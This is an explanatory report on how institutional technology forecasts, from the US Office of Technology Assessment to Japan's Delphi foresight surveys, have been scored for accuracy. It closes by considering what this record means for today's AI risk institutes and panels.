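# How accurate institutional technology assessments have been, and what follows for AI risk bodies

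## Who makes official technology assessments and what they claim

A technology assessment is a formal study, made for a public body, of how a technology will develop and what effects it will have. The public body is usually a legislature, ministry or regulator that must make a decision before anyone knows the outcome, such as whether to pay for a new kind of aircraft or license a reactor design. Governments have ordered such studies since the 1930s. Some come from permanent agencies, others from panels of outside experts who write one report and disband.

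A technology assessment normally includes forecasts about a technology and also considers its consequences for people, work, markets or politics. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a survey of forecasting methods from the US National Research Council, defines a technology forecast as a prediction of the invention, timing, performance or spread of a useful machine, material or process.

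### The Office of Technology Assessment

The best-known agency of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), worked for the US Congress from 1974 to 1995. Members of Congress wanted it because they had few ways to check the executive branch's technical claims. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history last updated in 2020, quotes Senator Edward Bartlett's 1963 complaint that committees too often took advice from the scientists who had devised a programme and would spend the money. By the Nixon years, Congress faced votes on a supersonic airliner, an antiballistic missile system and the Trans-Alaska pipeline. In *Technology Assessment*, Blair (1994), one of OTA's assistant directors, writes that a few of the legislators who passed the founding act in 1972 cared about technology assessment as such, but many more wanted Congress to regain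 power from the White House.

The act gave OTA the job of providing early indications of the "probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, technology assessment has no single authoritative definition, but in practice that phrase has served as the definition.

OTA's governing board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus the agency's director, who had no vote. The board appointed the director, decided which studies could begin and authorised the release of finished ones. By releasing a report, members certified that the staff had considered the relevant interests and put the draft through outside review, but not that they liked the result. Blair tells of a member who voted to release a controversial study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its policy options.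 Blair did not consider this hypocritical, since the member was judging the process when he or she voted and the politics in the press release. In its early years the board also helped appoint staff. It gave that up in the late 1970s, which Blair considered crucial to the agency's reputation for objectivity.

An OTA study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. Once the board had approved a proposal, a project team recruited an advisory panel of technical experts and interested parties, hired contractors for the main analyses, did its own research and held workshops. The draft then went out for review, sometimes to as many as a hundred people. A study typically took 18 to 24 months and cost around $500,000, not counting overheads. OTA did not ask its panels to agree because, according to Blair, Congress probably would not have asked for the study if a consensus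 had been available.

For similar reasons, the reports seldom recommended anything. They laid out options and the likely consequences of each. This was sensible politics for an agency whose board was split evenly between the parties, but it makes the agency's foresight hard to judge. A forecast of what will follow if Congress adopts a certain policy is conditional, so nobody can test it if Congress chooses a different policy or none.

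OTA produced nearly 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers, technical memoranda and workshop proceedings. Their subjects ranged from acid rain and nuclear waste to police body armour. OTA had 143 permanent staff for much of its existence, and temporary recruits brought the total to about 200 in the early 1990s.

According to the Congressional Research Service, critics complained that OTA's reports took too long for the pace of legislation, that some seemed biased, and that the agency answered to a narrow constituency within Congress. Their main argument in the final debate was that other bodies, such as the General Accounting Office or the National Academies, could do the same work. In 1995, during a wider drive to shrink the government, Congress ended OTA's funding, which had reached $21.3 million a year, and the agency closed on 29 September. Congress never repealed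 the founding act, so it could revive the agency by funding it again. Instead it turned to the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

The last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) lists Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries that had copied or adapted the OTA model. It also reprints a farewell speech by Amo Houghton, the last chairman of OTA's board. Houghton said that OTA had usually erred on the optimistic side, and that its studies of the Soviet bloc between 1985 and 1990 had made clear that the end of centrally planned economies was inevitable. He gave no count of forecasts to support either claim about OTA's accuracy.

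### Other makers of official forecasts

Military planners took up the subject earlier. In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the US Army Air Forces. The report reviewed wartime technology, discussed its implications and suggested future research. The National Research Council considers it arguably the start of modern technology forecasting. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, followed soon afterwards, and its early work for the Air Force included technology forecasts.

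A foresight exercise is an expert survey, usually national, about technology over the next few decades. Japan has run the longest series, with a large survey about every five years since the early 1970s. The sponsors mostly want to know where to put research money, so the questions cover hundreds of separate technologies and the answers tend to be dates.

Energy agencies, such as the International Energy Agency and the US Energy Information Administration, publish projections of demand, supply and prices, often year by year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews published climate research, including scenarios of future emissions. Much of this output is conditional, describing what will happen if governments keep their present policies or adopt a named alternative.

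Regulators need a different sort of study. A nuclear safety authority deciding whether to license a reactor wants to know how likely a serious accident is, but it may have few or no past accidents to base an estimate on. Its analysts therefore break the accident into a chain of smaller failures, estimate how often each one happens, and combine the estimates into a probability of the accident.

### The Delphi survey

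Many foresight exercises rely on the Delphi survey, which RAND developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Its inventors wanted the knowledge of a group of experts without the drawbacks of a meeting, where one forceful person can sway the others, talk drifts to irrelevant topics, and people who deliberate openly tend to conform. The National Research Council describes the procedure as follows.

1. The organisers send a questionnaire to a set of experts, who answer separately. In 1964, for example, RAND reported on a long-range Delphi whose participants had to list breakthroughs that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years.
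2. Each expert gives an answer and an argument for it.
3. The organisers combine the answers into a median, the middle value when they line all the answers up in order, and summarise the arguments without names.
4. They send the summary back and ask whether anyone would like to change an answer.
5. They repeat the last two steps until they reach a stopping point fixed beforehand: a set number of rounds, a consensus, or answers that have ceased to move.

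Suppose seven experts say when a certain machine will be in use, and their answers are 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 and never. The median is 2040. An average can't be calculated because one expert said never, which is one practical reason for using medians. In the second round, after seeing the summary, the experts answer 2034, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2042, 2050 and never. The dates now span 16 years instead of 30, and the median is still 2040.

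Organisers of a Delphi exercise hope that the group will converge on the right answer, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it. The seven experts in the example agree more closely after the second round, but they have learned only each other's opinions and arguments. Some researchers also believe that the push towards a group view suppresses useful information. If the organisers publish only the median, for example, readers won't see that one expert said "never", or why. Only later checks can show whether Delphi dates are accurate.

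### Five kinds of claim

Institutions make five kinds of claims about technology, whatever their methods. The examples here are about nuclear power, and their figures are invented. The first kind is an arrival claim, that a technology will exist or be in use ("power stations will one day run on nuclear fission"). The second adds a date ("the first nuclear power station will open by 1960"). The third is about a cost or quantity ("nuclear electricity will cost five cents a kilowatt-hour"). The fourth is an effect claim, about what the technology will do to people, work, markets or politics ("cheap nuclear electricity will draw factories away from the coalfields"). The fifth gives the probability of a rare disaster ("this reactor has a one-in-10,000 chance of melting its core in any given year").

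Some of these claims are easier to check than others. Anyone can find out whether nuclear power stations exist. Dates take slightly more care, because a small prototype may or may not count as an opening. Checking costs requires decent statistics and an adjustment for inflation. Claims about factories and coalfields are much harder to check, because factories move for many reasons and the checker has to decide how much of the movement was due to electricity prices. The reactor will very probably run for 40 years without melting its core whether the true yearly chance of a meltdown is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, so its own record does little to help anyone distinguish a good estimate from a bad one. The evidence on accuracy follows in the same order, from arrival and dates through costs and quantities to social effects and disasters.

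The National Research Council committee argued that a forecast succeeds if it leads to a better decision than people would have made without it. This is a reasonable argument against judging forecasts by accuracy, since a warning that prompts a government to prevent what it warned of would be wrong but useful. But the committee also conceded that nobody can tell whether a decision was good without hindsight, so somebody still has to review the results. A decision maker who must choose today how far to trust a panel has little to go on except how such panels have done before.

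### Today's AI risk bodies

Since 2023, governments have set up public institutes and official expert panels to assess the capabilities and dangers of AI. In this report, "AI risk bodies" means these institutes and panels. The four most relevant here are two international panels and two national institutes. Their published tasks mainly concern evidence and testing rather than prediction, though it is hard to describe an emerging risk without making some claim about the future.

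The International AI Safety Report is closest to the older expert panels. The countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned it in November 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that its purpose is to bring together the current scientific evidence on the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of its advisory panel. But the more than 100 experts who contributed, under the chairmanship of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the content.

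The United Nations has its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025, fulfilling a commitment member states made in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. Its task, which is broader than safety, is to assess how AI is changing people's lives and to give international negotiators the best available evidence. Its members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and scheduled the launch of a preliminary report for 1 July.

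Besides reviewing evidence, Britain's AI Security Institute runs experiments on AI models and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of those risks. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (OECD, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)*, 2026) and took its present name in early 2025. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up that department and responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

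The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name matches a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the old one's legal definition, so the name does not limit the centre to machines smarter than people.

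CAISSI sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is meant to help write guidelines and voluntary standards and make voluntary testing agreements with companies. It is also meant to evaluate capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Its other tasks include comparing American systems with those of adversaries, checking adversaries' systems for hidden malicious behaviour, and coordinating testing across the government. Unlike OTA, CAISSI also has an advocacy role, which is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

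CAISSI also lacks OTA's protections. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in November 2026, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and less than half of OTA's last full budget even before adjusting for inflation. Two former officials told Burke that centre officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politicians alter or mute the findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money. Burke also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on the safety of particular systems no longer appeared. On 24 November, however, the centre released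 draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system.

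## How old forecasts are turned into scores

To measure how accurate old forecasts were, a checker must first turn prose reports into a list of statements that can be marked right or wrong. The checker chooses documents, extracts statements, discards the vague ones, and rewords the rest. The checker then finds out what happened, applies a rule for success, and compares the result with a baseline, which is the score somebody could get with little knowledge or effort. Every step involves choices that affect the final figure, so two checkers can agree on every fact about what happened and still report very different accuracies.

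*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes the procedure in unusual detail. Mullins worked at Bryce Space and Technology, a consulting firm formerly called the Tauri Group. The client, Open Philanthropy (a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how far to trust forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Bryce had already checked shorter-range technology forecasts in work that led to *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013).

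### From documents to checkable statements

Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents for their analytical rigour and their relevance to its work. They included RAND's 1964 Delphi report, two NASA outlooks and several United Nations projections. Mullins dropped one, the Brundtland Commission's 1987 report on environment and development, because it only repeated other people's forecasts. Nobody has a complete list of old forecasts, so checkers cannot draw a random sample and must use what libraries kept and people remember. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, because people remember both striking successes and ridiculous failures. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Bryce study for Open Philanthropy, complains that most arguments on the subject consist of a few examples picked to suit the author's view.

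Military forecasts show the same problem on a smaller scale. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, searched for 1990s works about warfare in 2020 and kept five that gave enough technical detail. One is a novel by a US Army intelligence officer, and they remark on its "uncanny accuracy". An inaccurate novel would probably have been harder to find, so the sample may favour forecasts that came true.

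Evaluators then extract individual forecasts from the documents. Mullins's team took 769 from the 16 remaining documents, splitting any sentence that made two claims into two forecasts. Kott and Perconti instead merged similar claims by different authors and ended with 81. These decisions affect how much each source counts toward the overall score. *Facing the Future*, an OECD study, supplied 76 of the forecasts that Mullins's team could check, while a report from the US National Intelligence Council supplied one, so the OECD study affects the score far more.

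Many statements are too vague to check. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how often the weather forecasts had to be right to count as reliable. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked. Mullins discarded only eight statements for their wording, but the team could not verify more than 300 others, for lack of time or good information. This left 435, so the score covers only 57% of the forecasts, and the rest may have been more or less accurate. Official documents may be especially hard to check, because Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others.

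Rewording old forecasts to score them distorts them more than one might expect. Mullins's team used a fixed dictionary in which "soon" meant one to five years and "substantial" growth meant more than 30%. They treated "likely", "probably" and "should" as "will". They took "may", "could" and "possible" to mean a 40% to 60% chance, and excluded statements using those words because they didn't count them as forecasts. They also excluded statements of the form "because of X, Y will happen".

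Kott and Perconti kept hedged statements but removed the hedges. Where an author had written that a technology was possible by 2020 if some line of research made enough progress, they recorded a forecast that the technology "will be available" by 2020. A careful author is therefore marked wrong if the research stalls, and credited with confidence he or she never expressed if it succeeds. Kott and Perconti knew this was unfair to individuals, and they chose not to rank the forecasters partly because they had to ignore one source's long discussions of his uncertainties. The overall score also leaves out the hedges.

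Finding out what happened can be laborious. Mullins's team looked for two independent sources per forecast but accepted a single source in 15% of cases, mostly where one agency was the authority on the figures. Some forecasts concerned countries that no longer existed, such as Yugoslavia. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the team's two sources disagreed, and one covered only people aged 15 and over. The team rated 41% of the checked forecasts as needing moderate or heavy interpretation.

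Some forecasts predicted events that had already happened. RAND's 1964 experts expected the military to have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had entered service by 1942. The checkers suspected that they were misreading the forecast. Mullins later removed twelve extreme cases, all failures, from the statistical analysis. In five of them, the team had dated the event to before the forecast was made. Removing all twelve raised the overall hit rate, the share of checked forecasts judged correct, by only about one percentage point.

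Who grades the forecasts also matters. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, their ten graders were senior civilian scientists employed by the Army, and some of the forecasts came from an Army project. The study concluded that such forecasts are accurate enough to guide spending on long-term research, which is the laboratory's business. In medicine, Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, checked forecasts from a process they had run in 2001, and deliberately put some of the original panellists on the grading panel. This is reasonable because the people who made a forecast know best what they meant by it, but they also have a reason to remember it generously, and a vague forecast makes that easier.

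### Three rules for success

The Tauri Group and Bryce studies count a forecast as successful if the event happens within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a span of ten years, so the margin is three years and the event must happen between 1997 and 2003. A forecast made in 1970 for 2000 gets a margin of nine years either way. If the forecast was a range of dates, the studies use that range instead.

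The same studies measure timing error, the number of years between the forecast date and the actual one. The signed error is the actual year minus the forecast year, so it is negative when a technology came sooner than forecast. If two technologies were forecast for 1990 and one appeared in 1987 and the other in 1994, the signed errors are −3 and +4 years. The absolute errors, which ignore the sign, are 3 and 4 years. The average signed error (+0.5 years here) shows whether forecasters tend to be early or late, and the average absolute error (3.5 years) shows how far off they usually are.

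A forecast's timing error can be calculated only once the event has happened. Mullins could calculate it for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the final analysis. Most of the rest, which the average timing error leaves out, probably predicted events that had still not occurred, and these are the most over-optimistic forecasts of all. Any finding that forecast dates are too early as often as too late therefore applies only to events that happened, and is weak evidence about optimism in general.

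Kott and Perconti scored forecasts against the state of the technology at the target date. A forecast was entirely true if, by 2020, somebody in any technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it through tests and demonstrations, was selling it, or was using it in operations, even experimentally. They did not require use in combat, since that depends on whether there is a war. A forecast earned partial credit if the technology matched only part of the description, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) through about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to 1 (entirely true). Between four and ten experts graded each statement independently. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the experts who knew the field best.

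Japan's national foresight surveys use the simplest rule. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) explains how twelve expert panels reviewed the topics in five old surveys and marked each one "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized" as of the time of checking. "Partially realized" covers topics that had come about only in part, or from some points of view but not others. The surveys had asked for dates, but the panels did not check those dates because it is often difficult to say exactly when a technology arrived. The resulting realization rate is the share of forecast technologies that exist at the time of checking, whether or not they arrived on time, so it tends to rise the longer the checker waits.

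Suppose a panel forecasts in 1990 that by 2000 hospitals will be able to buy a robot that carries medicines to the wards and gives injections. In 2006 a company starts selling a robot that carries medicines, but no robot on the market can give injections.

This forecast fails under the 30% rule because nothing happened between 1997 and 2003. A checker who accepted the delivery robot as the event would record a timing error of +6 years. On Kott and Perconti's scale, the robot is half of what the panel described, so an assessor grading in 2006 would give about half credit. But their rule, read strictly, counts only what exists by the target date, so a robot that arrives six years late would get no credit. This problem hardly arose in their study, which they published in 2018, two years before its forecasts fell due. A Japanese panel would mark the forecast "partially realized" and include it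 in the realization rate. With a hundred forecasts like this one, the hit rate would be 0%, the average credit up to 50% and the realization rate 100%.

The rules also differ on how to score technologies that arrive early. Mullins's dictionary treats "by 2000" as a forecast for the year 2000 itself. If somebody wrote in 1980 that a technology would exist by 2000, and it appeared in 1990, the forecast fails because 1990 is outside the window of 1994 to 2006, even though the statement was literally true. Kott and Perconti would mark it entirely true, which suits an army that wants to know what it may face in 2020. Mullins's rule suits somebody deciding when to invest.

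A single study can also produce quite different figures depending on the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti report an average credit of 0.76, but 81% of the statements they scored were at least half true, and 89% pointed to research that was still active and promising. The rule can even change which forecasting method looks best. In the data of Fye and colleagues, experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

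### Baselines

A high hit rate may just mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can build a good record by predicting, for example, that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. To find out whether a panel had special knowledge, a checker needs to compare its record with that of a simpler method, such as a poll of educated people taken when the panel met or a straight line drawn through past data, on the same questions. Usually nobody took such a poll, and many questions have no past data.

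Mullins used random guessing instead, assuming that an event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span. This span is the longest forecast in the sample, 36 years, plus the largest timing error left after extreme cases were removed, 23 years. A ten-year forecast has a success window of seven years, counting the forecast year itself, so a random guess has a 7/59, or 12%, chance of success. A 36-year forecast has a window of 22.6 years and a 38% chance. The average chance across all forecast lengths from one to 36 years is 21%.

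Even by Mullins's own arithmetic, the 21% baseline is probably a little low, because about 60% of the forecasts looked more than 20 years ahead, where the windows are wide. Mullins also tested only whether each forecasting method did significantly worse than 21%. None did, and Mullins concluded that all of them beat guessing, but the test can't show that a method did better than guessing. Forecasts from expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, below the 21% for guessing. In an appendix, a second version of the test restores the extreme cases and counts one fewer success. There the experts' rate drops to 15%, and the shortfall is statistically significant at the 5% level. Some other methods did beat 21% by a wide margin.

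A more basic objection is that nobody in 1975 would have guessed like this. An ordinary newspaper reader knew that some inventions were close and others remote. Muehlhauser found the random baselines in the Tauri Group and Bryce studies unconvincing. He prefers the method of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts questions with a fixed set of answers. If the question is whether a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same, a random guesser is right one time in three, and the checker doesn't have to invent a span of years. This is still a low standard, because borders usually stay the same, and someone who always predicted that would be right much more often.

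### Calibration and the Brier score

Hit rates treat every forecast as a flat claim that something will or won't happen. If the forecasters gave probabilities, a checker can use two better measures, calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated panel gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

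Here are two invented panels that made forecasts about the same five events.

| Event | Outcome | Panel A's forecast | Squared gap | Panel B's forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 70% | 0.49 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.134** | | **0.200** |

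If anything above 50% counts as a forecast that the event will happen, both panels were right about four of the five events, a hit rate of 80%. Panel A has the better Brier score because it was less sure about event 3. A third panel that gave 40% to all five events would be perfectly calibrated, since two of the five happened, but its Brier score would be 0.24 because its forecasts didn't distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't. A checker therefore needs both calibration and the Brier score, and many more than five forecasts.

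None of this works unless the forecasts include probabilities. Suppose a panel's report says that ten things "will" happen, and five do. If the panel meant that each had an even chance, it was well calibrated, but if it was 90% sure of each, it was badly overconfident. Nobody can tell which from the word "will". Words such as "likely" are not much better, because readers take them to mean very different probabilities. A checker could supply a number, but would then be testing their own number instead of the panel's.

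*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, allows a rough check of forecasting accuracy. It lists 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century, and Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate the list. The panel's eight judges used a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating good enough to count as accurate.

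Whether this shows that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident depends on what they meant by agreeing with an estimate. Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90% to 95% of the innovations to arrive. He points to their second list of "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour amount to a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were likelier than that. On this reading they were far too confident. The argument seems persuasive, but it takes a fair amount of inference to recover a number that Kahn and Wiener could have stated.

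The medical forecasters of 2001 did publish their probabilities. Their panel gave five possible advances against Alzheimer's disease probabilities of 30%, 30%, 40%, 40% and 40% of being in widespread use within 20 years. The graders, working in 2017 and 2018, thought that none would arrive in time. If they were right, the Brier score is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16)/5, or 0.132. Shekelle and Goldman did not calculate it. Their graders used the categories "close to correct", "directionally correct" and "not correct", and rated four of the five forecasts close to correct, partly because researchers were still working on the ideas. Continuing research does not show whether 40% was a good estimate. The panel's probabilities implied that about two of the five advances would arrive. If the five were independent, there was still an 11% chance that none would, so this is only weak evidence that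 the panel was too optimistic.

### Missed developments

All these measures are based on what forecasters wrote, so they don't count missed developments, which are important events that an assessment did not foresee. Such omissions matter because an army can prepare for every weapon that was correctly forecast and still lose to one that wasn't. Kott and Perconti did not count missed developments, and admitted that this was perhaps a more serious limitation than any difficulty in grading.

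Counting missed technologies requires a rule for which ones were important enough to forecast. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) used sales. Funk took the 40 "breakthrough" technologies that *Technology Review* had picked in four annual lists between 2001 and 2005, set aside seven as too vague or broad, and found that four of the rest had markets above $10 billion. Funk then searched the business press for technologies that had reached that size by 2015 but weren't on the lists, and found eight, including smartphones and cloud computing. The magazine had therefore picked four of these twelve successes. Funk did not claim that the eight were a complete list, and finding more would only have lowered the share that the magazine had picked.

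Shekelle and Goldman instead asked their graders which innovations the panel had missed. For heart disease, the graders proposed 11 that the 2001 panel had overlooked, and two received the two-thirds majority needed to count. More might well have counted under a simple majority. Any such count depends heavily on the threshold, but leaving the misses out amounts to assuming there were none.

### Whether accuracy is the right test

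Some specialists doubt that forecasts should be judged by their accuracy. The National Research Council committee would rather judge a forecast by the decisions it leads to. Kott and Perconti report that Gene Rowe and George Wright, introducing a collection of papers on the Delphi method in 2011, suggested that the consensus experts reach while making a forecast may be worth more than the forecast's accuracy. Kahn and Wiener themselves wrote that they wanted to prepare policy-makers for whatever future arose.

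The strongest support for this view comes from warnings that prevent what they warned of. But a forecaster can protect such a warning by stating the condition it depends on, as in a forecast that a lake will lose its fish within 20 years if factories keep discharging waste at the present rate. If the government then stops the discharges, the checker should mark the forecast as untested rather than wrong.

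Usefulness also depends on accuracy more than these critics allow. Suppose a health ministry can spend $10 million now to prepare for a new technology, or lose $100 million if the technology arrives and the ministry isn't prepared. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of arrival is above 10%. A panel puts the chance at 5%, so the ministry does nothing. If events that this panel rates at 5% likely happen 30% of the time, the ministry has accepted an expected loss of $30 million to save $10 million. The forecast was clear and easy to act on, but it led the ministry to make the worse choice.

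Consensus can help research funders coordinate, and a foresight exercise may be worth paying for for that reason alone. But a ministry that plans around the predicted date needs that date to be right, and agreement doesn't guarantee that it is.

Judging forecasts by the decisions they led to is no easier than checking their accuracy. The checker would have to know what the ministry would have done without the report, and how that would have turned out. Checking a forecast's accuracy requires only the forecast, the outcome and a rule for scoring it.

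The critics are right that accuracy isn't enough, because a panel can be accurate about things that are obvious or unimportant. The remedy is to choose questions that a decision depends on and compare the answers with a baseline. Scoring may also make forecasters more careful. As far as Muehlhauser could find, neither the people who ran the best-known long-range forecasting studies nor their funders ever checked the results, so the forecasters had little to lose by being wrong.

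## National expert surveys checked after twenty years

Unlike most sponsors of forecasts, Japan's government has checked whether its old ones came true. About every five years since 1971, it has published a survey in which scientists and engineers say what they expect from technology over roughly the next 30 years. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government institute, has run the surveys since the fifth, in 1992, and expert panels have judged the older forecasts since then. Yokoo, who worked on the surveys at NISTEP, considers Japan the only country that can make such checks, because no other has kept a series going without a break. The twelfth survey had about 836 topics and looked ahead to 2055, according to NISTEP's invitation to respondents (2024).

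Committees of specialists write topics, which are short statements about a technology, such as "development of an HIV vaccine". Respondents rate each topic's importance and say when they expect it to happen, and the median of their dates becomes the forecast. The organisers follow the Delphi method, putting the same questions to the same people twice.

At the end of 2009, twelve panels reviewed the first five surveys and judged that about 70% of the topics had come about fully or partly, most of them only partly. The table shows the results of separate checks made about 20 years after each survey. The verdicts come from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, and the numbers of topics and respondents come from Yokoo. The institute has long helped to run the surveys, so its verdicts are not independent.

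| Survey | Topics | Respondents | Year of check | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1,316 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of topics that came about in full fell with every survey, from 28% to 10%. In the 1992 survey, about six in seven successes were only partial. If partial successes counted as half, the five surveys would score between 39% and 53%.

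### What the 70% measures

Two changes in the topics may explain part of the decline. The Institute for Future Engineering sorted the topics by how soon respondents had expected them, and short-term topics made up 24% of the first survey but only 1.7% of the fifth. Topics expected later had less room for delay before the check. This can't be the whole explanation, because the second survey had a larger share of short-term topics (32%) than the first but a lower rate of full realization. The committees also wrote more topics about the spread of a technology, as opposed to its invention or first practical use, and the share of these topics rose from 19% in the first survey to 27% in the fifth. The institute points out that the spread of a technology depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so panels often choose "partially realized".

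The panels were sometimes generous in judging a topic partly realized. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that came about more than five years early, and the panels rated all 13 as only partly realized. One was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, which respondents had expected in 2017. Another was that human efforts, such as using natural energy and producing less waste heat, would help balance the earth's heat budget by 2016. The panels decided in 2009 that both had already happened in part.

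Different panels have also judged the same survey quite differently. In 1994 the checkers found that 84% of the topics from 1977 had come about at least in part. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, a history of the Japanese surveys, reports 68% from a later check. Some topics may have become meaningless in the meantime, but the difference is about 100 topics, which suggests that the later panel was stricter. If so, some of the fall in full realization may also be due to changes in the graders.

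A more basic problem is that the realization rate ignores the forecast dates, so it doesn't depend on the respondents' answers. The 70% reflects how well the committees that wrote the topics chose them. They picked technologies they thought important and possible within about 30 years, and it would be surprising if most had come to nothing.

The committees could never have scored 100%, because, as Yokoo notes, they sometimes included rival technologies that couldn't both succeed and sometimes chose deliberately ambitious topics to explore a direction. Cuhls objects to counting how many forecasts came true at all, because a government may read a survey, change its priorities and stop supporting a technology. A survey may also lead a government to promote a technology. Cuhls writes that in 1972 ministries used the survey's results to signal to companies that they should bet on the fax machine.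 A success of this kind shows that the survey was useful, but it is weaker evidence of foresight because the forecast helped bring it about.

Yokoo and Okuwada (2012), in *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, conclude that the surveys are valuable for giving ideas about the direction of technology in the distant future. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that the surveys can predict when something will happen.

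### A second check, of the surveys from 1992 to 2001

A more recent check used a more careful procedure and again produced a figure of about 70%. NISTEP commissioned the Institute for Future Engineering to review 1,596 topics from the surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001. According to the institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), the reviewers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles, then sent the topics they couldn't settle to NISTEP's network of experts in an online questionnaire. Specialists with experience in foresight work made the final decisions. NISTEP published its own report, Kuroki and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*, in 2023.

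This 70% isn't directly comparable with the first one. The reviewers took only 147 topics from the 1992 survey, all of which earlier panels had marked as unrealized. The rate for the other 1,449 topics must lie between about 67% and 77%, depending on how many of the 147 had since come about. The reviewers also counted a topic once if it appeared unchanged in both the 1997 and 2001 surveys. The earlier checks had graded each survey separately, so a topic that respondents kept postponing could count as several failures. Both figures count partial as well as full successes.

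### Fields and reasons for failure

In the 2009 review, topics in health care, the life sciences, safety and the environment did well when partial realization was counted. Information and communications topics did well on the stricter measure of full realization. Transport and energy topics did badly. Topics respondents expected soon came about more often than distant ones, and topics they thought unimportant came about less often, though there were exceptions in information technology.

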